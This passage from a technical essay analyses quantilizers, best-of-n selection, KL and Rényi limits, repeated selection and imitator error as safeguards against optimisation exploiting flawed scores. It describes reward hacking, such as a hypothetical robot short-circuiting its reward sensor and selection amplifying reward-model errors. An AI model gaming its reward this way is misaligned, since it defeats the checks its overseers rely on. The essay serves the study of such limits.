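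Sometimes no value of q works. On a grid that is already efficient, the only plans with large forecast savings may be harmful. If these make up 1% of the people's plans, a 1% quantilizer always returns one. The problem is then with the score. Accepting every plan that scores within 5% of the highest possible score would make this worse, although it would help on grids where accepting a fixed share of plans lets in too many mediocre ones.

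A better remedy is to design the task so that safe plans can reach the top score. If the managers know that safe plans can save 3%, they can stop counting savings beyond that. All plans that save at least 3% then tie for the top score. A quantilizer that breaks ties according to human probabilities will mostly return safe plans, provided people write many more safe plans than harmful ones at that level. The managers have to be right about this, but it is easier to judge than which extreme plans are harmful.

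### Limiting KL divergence protects much less

A developer might limit the KL divergence from the human distribution instead of the largest probability ratio. A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but limiting the divergence to 4.6 nats gives far weaker protection against a rare disaster than limiting the ratio to 100.

Suppose people produce a disaster with probability h, and the new distribution produces one with probability s but otherwise keeps the human proportions. The KL divergence is

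s ln(s/h) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − h)]

With h at one in a million and s at 0.38, the first term is 4.88 and the second is −0.30, for a total just under 4.6 nats. The limit therefore allows a disaster 38% of the time. It cannot allow much more, because grouping outputs into "disastrous" and "other" never increases the divergence between two distributions. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves this property, known as data processing.

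| Human probability | Highest probability with KL limited to 4.6 nats | Highest probability with a ratio cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 38% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 25% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 18% | 1 in 10 billion |

If the disaster is a thousand times rarer among people, it is also a thousand times rarer under the ratio cap, but the KL figure changes little because it depends on the logarithm of the rarity. Kwa and colleagues found an extreme example while searching for text that their reward model would score highly: a string with a probability of about e^(−1340) under the language model. Returning it 1% of the time would add only about 13 nats to the KL divergence.

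KL divergence is an even worse guide to expected cost when the possible losses have no clear upper limit. Suppose the chance that a human plan has a hidden cost above x thousand dollars is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. The average hidden cost is then $2,000, and the probability of a loss above $1 billion is one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000, while keeping the relative probabilities above and below $1 billion the same, multiplies the average hidden cost by about eleven. The new distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats from the original. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence over a thousand times larger, but it can at most double the average cost.

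This is a case of Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy-tailed scores. For any distribution with such scores, there is another with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. If the tails are light, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average score. Capping the probability ratio at R limits the expected cost to R times the human distribution's average cost, whether the tails are heavy or light.

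KL is not misleading for a filter, since the ratio cap follows directly from it. The weakness matters when a training process determines the distribution and KL is the only restraint, as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Even then, the probability of a disaster reaches 38% only if its score is high enough. Kwa and colleagues point out that a score with an upper limit or light tails prevents the collapse they describe.

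### Intermediate limits

Quantilizers and KL-penalised optimisers belong to one family. Suppose a developer chooses the output distribution S to maximise the average score minus a constant γ times the Rényi divergence of order α from the human distribution. At order 1, where the divergence is KL, the solution multiplies each output's human probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/γ). A high enough score can therefore raise an output's probability by any factor. At infinite order, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio of an output's probability under S to its human probability, so the solution is a quantilizer. Orders between 1 and infinity give intermediate rules.

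Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same numerical limit is stricter at a higher order. The protection it offers against a rare event follows from an inequality that *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls probability preservation:

S(A) ≤ [e^(D_α) × H(A)]^((α−1)/α)

Here A is any set of outputs and D_α is the divergence of S from H. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) gives a short proof. Let L(x) be the ratio S(x)/H(x). The probability S(A) is the average of L over human outputs, counting those outside A as zero. Hölder's inequality bounds this average by (E[L^α])^(1/α) · H(A)^((α−1)/α), where E is the average over human outputs. Writing E[L^α] in terms of D_α gives the result.

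With a limit of ln 100 and a human probability of one in a million, the expression in brackets is 10⁻⁴. The figure for order 1 comes from the KL calculation, because the inequality gives no useful bound at that order.

| Order of the divergence | Limit on the probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 38% |
| 1.5 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.025% |
| Infinite (ratio cap) | 0.01% |

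Moving from KL to order 2 cuts the limit by a factor of 38, which is most of the absolute reduction. Moving from order 2 to a ratio cap cuts it by a further factor of 100.

Order 2 is also practical for training. It corresponds to the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average over S of S(x)/H(x) − 1. An output whose probability has risen by a factor of 380,000 contributes about 380,000 to this average each time it occurs, but only about 13 to the KL divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore recommend χ² penalties in reinforcement learning. When they trained language models with each kind of penalty, the median true reward over five training runs was 16.9 with χ² and 16.8 with KL, compared with 16.4 for the starting model and 9.2 with no penalty. The choice between the two penalties mattered much less than having one. (A larger reward model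 stood in for the truth, so the test could not reveal harms that both models missed.)

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that replaces the limit on hidden cost with a correlation. Let r be the correlation between score and true value across ordinary outputs, and measure both in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For normally distributed scores, this guarantees that best-of-2 improves on the people if r is above about 0.21. The threshold rises to 0.67 for best-of-10, 0.93 for best-of-100 and 0.99 for best-of-1,000.

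A rare disaster can lower the correlation so much that even small n is harder to justify than these figures suggest. Suppose the forecast saving is accurate except for blackouts, which cost $10 billion and occur once in a million plans regardless of the forecast. If savings have a standard deviation of $1 million, the blackouts add enough variance to reduce the correlation to 0.10, and the theorem guarantees nothing even for best-of-2. Taylor's bound still justifies best-of-2, which raises the average saving by about $560,000 and the expected hidden cost by at most $10,000.

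### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

Taylor's bound assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. Carey drops this assumption in a framework called the robust reward problem, where true performance is the sum of the score and a hidden reward that may be positive or negative. The developer knows only that the people's average hidden reward is at least −k, and wants the rule with the best guaranteed performance. Which rule that is depends on how good or bad the hidden reward can be.

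| Hidden reward of any output | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximising or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − c, or people's average score − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | People's average score − k |

When the upper limit on hidden benefit is zero, the guarantee in the first row is Taylor's. Raising the limit weakens the guarantee quickly, because hidden benefits in most outputs can offset a larger harm in the rest and leave the people's average unchanged. For a 1% quantilizer, each dollar added to the limit adds $99 to the worst-case loss. If k and c are both $10,000, that loss is $1.99 million, compared with $1 million when c is zero.

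If harm is bounded but benefit is not, we can't infer anything about the outputs a quantilizer keeps from the fact that people do well on average. Those outputs could all have the worst possible hidden reward while the discarded ones have large hidden benefits that keep the average high. The quantilizer then guarantees only its average score minus c, and a maximiser guarantees more because its score is higher.

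In the four-plan example, suppose scores are in millions of dollars and k is $10,000. Maximising guarantees 9 − c, and imitating guarantees 3.74. Maximising is better if no plan can do more than $5.26 million of hidden damage. That limit is plausible for a plan that affects one substation, but not for one that affects a whole country. Carey's theorem, as stated, puts every rule's guarantee below both values. The proof supports only the weaker claim that no rule's guarantee exceeds the larger of the two, which is enough for the conclusion.

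If the benefits and harms that the score omits can be arbitrarily large, any departure from imitation can be disastrous. Plan A, which people write 45% of the time, may include maintenance whose benefits the score omits, while plan D may do serious damage. However large these effects are, they can cancel out exactly in the average over people's plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 never returns plan A and returns plan D five times as often as people do, so it loses the benefit and multiplies the harm. MIRI notes Taylor's related result that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

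Carey concludes that quantilizers' guarantees are useful only when the hidden reward has an upper limit. This is correct if the developer knows only the people's average hidden reward, in which benefits can offset harms, but a different kind of knowledge would make the guarantees useful even without that limit.

In a January 2016 LessWrong post, Taylor presents quantilizers as a way to avoid Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being good once somebody optimises for it. In this view, the score is an estimate of true value that is reasonably accurate for ordinary outputs. Suppose its average absolute error over people's outputs is at most k. Because the error is absolute, overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. A rule with ratio cap R then has an average absolute error of at most R × k, so its true performance is at least its average score minus R × k.

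An adversary would gain nothing by making the score too low anywhere, since that would use up permitted error and leave the developer better off. The adversary therefore puts all the error into overestimates, which reduces the problem to one Taylor had already solved, and the solution is a quantilizer. If doing nothing has a value of zero, the developer should act only when the quantilizer's guaranteed value is above zero.

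This assumption is more natural than a ban on hidden benefits, but it is hard to check. A developer could find common errors by having experts carefully evaluate a few thousand human plans and comparing their verdicts with the forecast savings. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss a $10 billion blackout that occurs once in a million plans, even though it adds $10,000 to the average error.

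## What happens when selection is repeated

The guarantees so far cover a single choice, but selection can be repeated. Software can select at every step as a language model writes its answer a few words at a time, or as an agent takes one action after another. A developer can also train a model on its own selected outputs and then select again. Each choice has its own ratio cap, and the caps can multiply across choices.

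### Choosing at every step

Suppose a plan for the grid is a series of 20 decisions. For each decision, the software draws four samples from the imitator, keeps the one with the highest score and moves on. The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its decisions, each given the ones before it. Selection can raise each of those probabilities at most fourfold, so it can raise the probability of a whole plan by a factor of at most

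4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

The probability ratios from each step multiply, so their logarithms, and therefore the KL divergences, add. Beirami and colleagues proved that selecting the best of n at each step gives a total KL divergence of at most (ln n − (n−1)/n) times the average number of steps. For best-of-4, that is at most 0.636 nats per step, or 12.7 nats for a 20-step plan.

The software could instead write four complete plans and keep the best one. It would still draw 80 decisions, so it would use about the same amount of compute, but the ratio cap would be 4 and the KL divergence at most 0.64 nats.

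Adding 1 to the KL divergence and taking the exponential approximates the cap for a single choice among many samples. For these 20 choices, it gives about 900,000, which is more than a million times too low. The logarithm of the cap exceeds the KL divergence by 0.75 nats at each step, or 15 nats in total, and this method adds only 1.

Developers already use repeated selection. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced a blockwise form of best-of-n, in which the software draws several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. The score estimates how good the finished answer will be. The method reaches similar rewards with far fewer samples than choosing among finished answers, about a tenth as many by Beirami and colleagues' estimate.

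The saving arises because the total score of a long sequence tends to stay close to its average, since good and bad steps largely cancel out, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains. The number of samples needed to find a sequence that is well above average at every step therefore grows exponentially with its length. The table illustrates this for 20 decisions whose savings are independent and normally distributed, with gains given in standard deviations of the saving from one decision.

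| Rule | Average total gain | Ratio cap for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 whole plans | 4.6 | 4 |
| Reject the worst 21% at each decision | 7.2 | 100 |
| 1% quantilizer over whole plans | 11.9 | 100 |
| Best of 280,000 whole plans | 20.6 | 280,000 |
| Best of 4 at each decision | 20.6 | 1.1 trillion |

Selecting at each decision achieves with 80 samples what would otherwise take 280,000 complete plans. Its KL divergence is only slightly higher (12.7 nats against 11.5), but its ratio cap is about four million times larger. A developer who wants to keep the cap at 100 over 20 decisions can reject only about a fifth of the samples at each one, and a single choice among whole plans gives better results under the same cap.

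*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives figures for real dialogue. With blocks of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), the upper bound on the KL divergence was 2.9 nats when the software chose between two continuations and 27.7 nats when it chose among 16. These bounds imply answers of about 15 blocks. The ratio cap for 15 choices among 16 continuations is 16¹⁵, or about a billion billion. One choice among 16 finished answers has a ratio cap of 16 and a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats. A KL limit per token or per block is therefore not very informative until it is multiplied by the number of tokens or blocks in the output. Experiments on imitators suggest that the total KL budget matters more than the budget per token.

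### Harm from one step and harm from a sequence

Many harms can't increase by anywhere near the cap of a trillion. Suppose a single decision can cause a blackout, and people make such a decision one time in a million in every state the grid can reach. Best-of-4 raises this rate to at most four in a million. Over 20 decisions, the chance of a blackout is then at most 80 in a million, by the union bound. Under plain imitation the chance would be about 20 in a million, so selection multiplies the risk by at most four.

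This argument holds only if the harm rate is low in every state that selection leads to, including states that people seldom reach. A human operator might do routine maintenance on a reserve power station without hesitation because three others are running. If selection for savings has already closed those three, the same decision blacks out the country. The average harm rate over the situations people normally face would not reveal this problem.

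Some harms require several steps. Suppose the grid has five reserve stations, the managers review one each year, and the country loses power only if all five close. At each review, people close the station 1% of the time, independently of earlier reviews. Closing it always gets the highest score.

| Rule | Chance of closing one station | Chance of closing all five |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
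| Best-of-4 at each review | 3.9% | 1 in 11 million |
| Best-of-100 at each review | 63% | 10% |
| 1% quantilizer at each review | 100% | 100% |
| One choice among 100 five-year plans | – | At most 1 in 100 million |

The 1% quantilizer uses its whole allowance at every review, making closure 100 times as likely as it is when people decide. Over five reviews, these factors multiply to 100⁵, or ten billion. No single closure is strange by human standards, since people make the same decision once in every hundred reviews, but they almost never make it five times in a row.

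According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's original paper, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing over whole strategies preserves the cost bound but achieves little when there are many separate decisions. For 10,000 independent decisions with normally distributed scores, a 1% quantilizer over whole strategies improves the average decision by 0.027 standard deviations. Quantilizing each decision separately improves it by 2.67 standard deviations, but loosens the cost bound to a factor of 100^10,000.

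The dilemma disappears if hidden costs add up and the cost of each decision doesn't depend on the others. Quantilizing each decision separately then multiplies the total expected cost by at most 1/q, just as for one decision. Taylor studied repeated games under a similar assumption. This assumption might suit a system that answers unrelated questions from different people, but it fails for the five reserve stations, where the harm comes from the combination of decisions.

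### Limiting how often each state occurs

A middle course is to let penalties depend on the state of the world and limit how much more often selection brings about each state. Quantilal control does this for a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. The developer knows all of these, along with the score of each state and the share of time that people would spend in it (later times can count for less). Each state also has a penalty that the developer doesn't know. The penalty depends only on the state, is never negative, and averages at most k when people are in charge.

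Let R be the largest ratio between the share of time a policy spends in any state and the share people spend there. The worst possible average penalty is then R × k, by the same argument as for a single choice. The quantilal policy maximises

average score − k × R

This differs from quantilizing every action, because R doesn't multiply from one step to the next. It also differs from drawing at random from the top fraction of states, because a policy has to travel to a good state, and the states it passes through also count towards R.

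A policy that uses its whole history gets no better guarantee than the best policy that uses only the current state and the time. If the weight on later times shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the state alone is enough. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the best policy here may have to choose its actions at random. An algorithm can compute it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

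Recording which of the five reserve stations are open takes only 32 states. If people spend one ten-billionth of their time with all five closed, a policy that spends 1% of its time there has an R of at least 100 million, and the guarantee will usually rule that policy out. But if the state records only today's electricity demand, the hidden penalty can't depend on how many stations are closed, so the guarantee doesn't cover the blackout. Recording more detail requires more states. With 40 stations there would be about a trillion, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number is of little use. The developer must also know the transition probabilities beforehand, which for a national grid would be the harder requirement.

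*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also applies quantilization to states, but without a human distribution. The agent sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each state. In a few corrupt states, the reward it sees differs from the true one. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. A robot that maximises the observed reward will stay in the shower.

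Their quantilizing agent wanders at random until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Suppose b of the N states are corrupt, and for every δ at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)N states then qualify, and in the worst case the corrupt ones among them are worth nothing. The agent's average true reward in the long run is at least

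δ × [1 − b/((1 − δ)N)]

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(b/N), which guarantees the agent at least (1 − √(b/N))² of the greatest possible reward. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of that reward.

Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by staying in one state, so it would have to choose among policies instead of states. Everitt and colleagues point out that picking at random from the high-reward policies can fail badly. If there are many ways to reach one corrupt state, most of those policies may get their reward from it, and a random choice will then probably pick one of them. A quantilizer choosing among whole plans for the grid could fail in the same way if most of its top-scoring plans exploited a single mistake in the forecast.

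As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues assign separate sets of rewarding states to different policies and choose each policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. A policy that draws reward from many states is less likely to depend on a corrupt one. However, the guarantee weakens if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, and they say the general version is unsuitable for practical use.

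They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, one or more goal squares had a reward of 0.9, and empty squares had a reward of 0.1. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt square and got a true reward of 0.03 or less. With four goal squares, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 depending on its threshold, close to the 0.72 expected from picking uniformly at random among the five high-reward squares. With one goal square, picking this way would give 0.45, but the agent averaged 0.38 at the lowest threshold and only 0.05 at the highest. The theory doesn't explain this difference, because all the thresholds allow the same two squares.

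### Adding a safety layer after training

Selection at each step can cause problems even when it removes only unsafe actions. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, study imitators with a safety layer, a final stage that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. They compare an imitator trained with the layer to one that receives it only at deployment. They measure error as the difference in total cost between the imitator and the human demonstrator over T steps.

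If training with the layer brings the imitator's states and actions to within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's, the error is at most proportional to ε × T. If the layer is added only at deployment, the error can grow in proportion to ε × T², up to the maximum possible over T steps. Geiger and Straehle prove that the error can grow no faster than T², provided the demonstrator always acts safely and the layer changes only actions the demonstrator never takes.

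They explain the difference with the example of a driver who always keeps a constant distance from the car in front. An imitator trained on this driver occasionally makes a small error and drifts too close. During training without the safety layer, it passes through an unsafe position and learns to recover. On deployment, the layer blocks the unsafe position and sends the car onto the side strip. The imitator was never on the side strip in training, so it has not learned to leave it and stays there for the rest of the journey.

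Suppose the imitator makes this error once in 1,000 steps. On average, it spends about 5 steps on the side strip in a 100-step journey and about 19 in a 200-step journey. Doubling the length of the journey roughly doubles both the chance of an error and the time remaining after it. An imitator that can recover within two steps would lose an average of only 0.2 steps in the shorter journey and 0.4 in the longer one.

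In Geiger and Straehle's experiment with recorded highway traffic, imitators trained with a safety layer did only slightly better than those given the layer after training. Neither kind crashed or left the road, while comparable imitators without a safety layer did so in 11% to 22% of runs. Training with the layer reduced the average final position error by 0.5% to 4.5%, depending on the version. The measurements covered only four seconds of driving, which gives errors little time to accumulate, so they are weak evidence about long tasks.

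If a developer adds a safety filter to an imitator's actions after training, even a perfectly accurate filter can steer the imitator into situations missing from its training data. One remedy is to train the imitator with the filter running. Another is to filter complete courses of action, because the imitator then produces each one without interruption.

### Filtering, retraining and filtering again

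Selection can also accumulate over rounds of training. Suppose a developer draws plans from the imitator, keeps the top 10%, trains a new model to reproduce those plans, and repeats this with the new model. The top 10% of the new model's plans are the top 1% of the original's. If training works perfectly, the model after five rounds produces only plans from the original's top 0.001%, so it is a quantilizer with q = 0.00001. Its ratio cap is 100,000 and its KL divergence from the original imitator is 11.5 nats.

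A single filter as strong as the five rounds combined would need 100,000 draws for every plan it accepts. With retraining, each round needs ten draws for every plan it keeps, so the five rounds need 50 in total, and the final model then needs one draw per plan. If the original imitator writes a disastrous plan one time in a million, and such plans have the highest scores, the final model writes one 10% of the time. A sixth round would raise this to 100%. A developer who compares each model only with the one before it will see each time that no plan has become more than 10 times as likely, which looks harmless.

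These figures assume that each new model reproduces the accepted plans exactly, but a real network learns from a limited sample. If the developer draws 10,000 plans in the first round, there is only a 1% chance that any of them is disastrous, so the new model may never be trained on a disastrous plan. But it may learn a general pattern from the plans it is trained on, such as cutting reserves, and extend it to plans that the original imitator would hardly ever produce. The ratio cap doesn't limit this, because it applies to how plans are selected and not to what a network learns from them.

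Best-of-n can accumulate in the same way. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) train a language model to imitate the output of best-of-n, which developers call distillation, so that a single draw is as good as the best of several. Choosing the best of n samples from a model that already behaves like best-of-n is equivalent to choosing the best of n² from the original, and after m rounds the result is best-of-nᵐ. Twenty rounds of best-of-2 therefore amount to best-of-1,048,576.

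Adding up the KL divergences of the rounds gives the wrong total here. Each model is only 0.19 nats from the one before, which adds up to 3.9 nats over 20 rounds, but the final model is 12.9 nats from the original. (For repeated filtering, the sum happens to be correct.) Making 20 successive decisions with best-of-4 gives about the same KL divergence as these 20 rounds, but the ratio cap is about a trillion for the decisions and about a million for the rounds. The rounds all use the same ranking of complete outputs, whereas each decision has its own ranking.

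Sessa and colleagues also show that, when no two outputs tie, best-of-n is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of an output's percentile and the penalty has a weight of 1/(n−1). The weight is 1 for one round of best-of-2 but about one in a million after 20 ideal rounds, so the penalty then does almost nothing to keep the model close to its starting point.

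Their practical algorithm trains the model continuously, rather than in separate rounds, towards the best of two samples from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of the model's own past weights. When they applied it to Google's Gemma 7B, the reward kept rising and the KL divergence from the original grew steadily. At a given KL divergence, the reward was higher than with a standard reinforcement learning method. Sessa and colleagues count it as an advantage that the developer need not choose n in advance. But the length of training then determines how much selection takes place, and the method has no rule for when to stop, even though they accept that selecting with too large an n eventually exploits errors in the reward model. Their optional extra KL penalty keeps the model close to the moving anchor, which slows the drift but doesn't limit how far the model eventually moves from the original.

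## How errors in the imitator are multiplied by selection

The cost bound for an exact human distribution holds for whatever distribution the samples come from. When they come from an imitator, it limits harm relative to the imitator's own harm rate and no longer to the people's. For any set A of harmful outputs and any rule that picks one of n samples,

S(A) ≤ n × M(A)

In the grid example, best-of-100 returns a disastrous plan at most 0.01% of the time when people write the plans. When the imitator writes them, its error raises that bound by a factor of 100, to 1%.

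To get back to a guarantee based on human behaviour, the developer has to bound M(A) in terms of H(A). How well this works depends on how the developer measures the imitator's error.

### Three measures of error

The most useful measure is the largest ratio between the two distributions. If the imitator never gives an output more than r times its human probability, then

S(A) ≤ n × r × H(A)

For disastrous plans in the grid example, r is 100, which gives 100 × 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 1% again. This limit stays proportional to the human rate, so anything that people never do remains impossible after selection. Ordinary training does not guarantee any such r. A developer would have to show that the imitator does not exaggerate the probability of any output, even one that people produce once in a billion times.

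Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outputs. If it is e, then M(A) is at most H(A) + e, and

S(A) ≤ n × (H(A) + e)

Here the error is added to the human rate, so it doesn't shrink when the harm is rare. With e = 0.1%, the bound for best-of-100 is about 10% whether people cause the harm once in a million plans or never. The bound is uninformative once n reaches 1/e, which is 1,000 samples in this case.

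The third measure, KL(H‖M), is the one that training reduces. It averages the log ratio over the outputs that people produce. Cohen and colleagues note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a developer can typically expect only that this divergence is small. Suppose an imitator copies people perfectly, except that with probability 1 − exp(−d), for some small d, it writes something no person would write. Every human output then has exp(−d) times its human probability, so the log ratio is d for all of them and the divergence is exactly d.

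If the inhuman output has the highest score, best-of-n avoids it only when all n samples do. Best-of-n therefore returns it with probability

1 − exp(−n × d)

With d = 0.01 and n = 100, a single sample is inhuman 1% of the time, but the selected output is inhuman 63% of the time. No imitator with the same divergence can have a higher rate of outputs that people never produce, because grouping outputs into "human" and "inhuman" cannot increase the KL divergence.

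The table compares the three limits. The first two assume a human harm rate of one in a million, and the third concerns an output that people never produce.

| n | Ratio r = 100 | Total variation e = 0.1% | Training divergence d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | No limit | 99.995% |

A 1% quantilizer has the same ratio cap as best-of-100, but it does worse in the last column. The inhuman output fills almost all of its top 1%, so the quantilizer returns it 99.5% of the time.

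These derivations are elementary and describe the worst case, in which all the imitator's error falls on harmful outputs and those outputs score higher than everything else. Much of a real imitator's error is probably more mundane, such as using the word "however" slightly too often, and no amount of selection will make that harmful.

Still, a developer who knows only d can't tell which kind of error is present. The grid imitator's hundredfold error in the rate of disasters adds only 0.00009 nats to KL(H‖M), an increase that ordinary noise in the training loss would hide.

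### Why long outputs make this worse

The divergence d applies to a whole output and is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An error of 0.01 nats per token raises perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by only 1%, but over 500 tokens it gives d = 5. The imitator could then write something inhuman with probability 1 − exp(−5), or 99.3%, before any selection.

To limit inhuman outputs to 1% under best-of-100, d would have to be about 0.0001, or 0.0000002 nats per token. A developer couldn't confirm a divergence that small from the training loss, because the loss is the imitator's divergence plus the people's own unpredictability, and nobody knows that unpredictability to seven decimal places.

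It doesn't follow that long outputs are always hopeless. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate an earlier result about training on N complete demonstrations. If the developer chooses among K candidate models and one of them is exactly the human distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained imitator satisfies

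D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ)/N

D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√M(x) − √H(x))² over all outputs. The length of the output does not appear in the bound. Grouping outputs can't increase this distance either, which gives a limit on the imitator's harm rate:

M(A) ≤ (√H(A) + D)²

For a rare harm, this bound is far tighter than the total variation bound, because D is squared. Suppose there are a million candidate models, the developer wants 95% confidence, and people's harm rate is one in a million. With 6,000 demonstrations, as in WebGPT, the harm rate is at most 0.58% for one sample and 58% for best-of-100. With six million demonstrations, these limits fall to 0.0011% and 0.11%.

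A neural network has far more than a million candidate settings, though. With a billion 16-bit weights, ln K is about 11 billion, so the bound is uninformative until there are tens of billions of demonstrations. Networks usually learn from far less data than this count suggests, but the guarantee depends on the count.

The result also fails if no candidate model matches the human distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the best available model can then have a squared distance of only ε² from the human distribution, while next-token training picks one whose squared distance is proportional to ε² times the length of the output. Other training objectives that sum a loss at each token don't remove this growth. A different estimator avoids it but requires an impractical amount of computation. For the simple class of models they study in detail, they also prove, under a standard cryptographic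 assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the growth.

### Omission and addition

An imitator can leave out things people do or add things they don't. The table compares two imitators. One never writes an output that people write 1% of the time, and the other has a 1% chance of writing an output that people never write. Both write all other outputs in the same relative proportions as people do. The last row assumes that people cause disasters at a rate of one in a million, and that the added output is disastrous and gets the highest score.

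| | Omission | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| KL(H‖M), which training reduces | Infinite | 0.01 nats |
| KL(M‖H) | 0.01 nats | Infinite |
| Total variation | 1% | 1% |
| Largest ratio M/H | 1.01 | Infinite |
| Limit on disasters under best-of-100 | 0.0101% | 63% |

The omission makes the imitator less useful, especially if the missing output is a brilliant plan that selection would have found, but it has almost no effect on safety. The addition may go unnoticed for years in a system that draws one sample at a time, then become the usual output once somebody adds best-of-100. Total variation is the same for both errors. The training loss is infinite for the omission and only 0.01 nats for the addition, even though the addition is more dangerous. Training therefore pushes an imitator to give some probability to almost everything.

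Keeping a selected output close to the imitator needn't keep it close to the people being imitated, however small the training divergence is. Cohen and colleagues also illustrate this with a coin. The trusted person always chooses tails, and the imitator chooses heads with some small probability. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

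Omissions are harmless only while they are small. If the imitator leaves out a share s of what people write, everything else becomes 1/(1 − s) times as likely. An imitator that never wrote plan A, which people choose 45% of the time, would make every other plan about 1.8 times as likely. The omitted output could also be a cautious one, such as a note telling the managers to call the control room before doing anything.

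An imitator that made only errors of omission would restore the original guarantee. Cohen and colleagues designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator ranks candidate models of the demonstrator by their probability given the data so far, and drops those with too small a share of the probability. It then gives each output the lowest probability assigned by any remaining model. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

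If the true human distribution is in the set, the imitator never gives an output a higher probability than the people do, so r is at most 1. The probability that best-of-n selects an output in A is then at most n × H(A), the same bound as for samples from the people, provided that requests for help count among the n draws.

The true distribution stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the probability that the imitator initially assigned to the true distribution and α is the smallest probability that guarantees a model a place in the set. The proof uses the inverse of the true distribution's current probability, which starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

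This requires a lot of caution. If w is one in a billion, 99% confidence requires α to be 10⁻¹¹, so even a model with very little support can block an output. Requests for help still become rare eventually, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. But the imitator as defined requires too much computation to run. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, though they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible.

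### Filtering before or after training

A developer can avoid searching through the imitator's errors by applying the score to the human demonstrations instead. The developer ranks the demonstrations, keeps the top fraction q, and trains an imitator on those. At deployment the imitator produces a single sample, with no further selection. If the total variation errors of the two imitators are e and e′, the limits are:

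- train, then select: S(A) ≤ (H(A) + e)/q
- select, then train: S(A) ≤ H(A)/q + e′

If selection comes before imitation, it still multiplies the human harm rate but not the imitator's error. With q = 1%, a human harm rate of one in a million and an imitator error of 0.1% in either order, the limit on the harm rate is 10% if selection comes last and 0.11% if it comes first.

This comparison is too generous, because an imitator trained on 1% of the demonstrations will usually be less accurate. If total variation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, e′ is ten times e and the limit rises from 0.11% to 1.01%, which is still about a tenth of the limit for selecting last.

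Even this advantage disappears under the Hellinger bound. Keeping a fraction q of the demonstrations divides both H(A) and D² by q, so the bound becomes (√H(A) + D)²/q, the same as when selection comes last. If the imitator's errors come only from a shortage of data, the order may therefore make little difference for rare harms.

The order matters more for errors that extra demonstrations would not remove, such as those that arise when a model cannot represent what people do or retains patterns from earlier training on the whole internet. Selecting last also favours errors that score well. Selecting first never applies the score to the imitator's output, so the imitator's errors have no particular tendency to score well.

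*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) filters the data before training the final imitator. The method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded behaviour without trying anything for itself. It first estimates the long-run reward of each recorded action. For each situation, it then draws 100 actions from a preliminary imitator and sets a threshold at the estimated reward that a chosen share τ of them fall below. It removes the recorded actions below the threshold and trains a new imitator on the rest. With τ = 0.9, about a tenth of the data remains, so the filter acts as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

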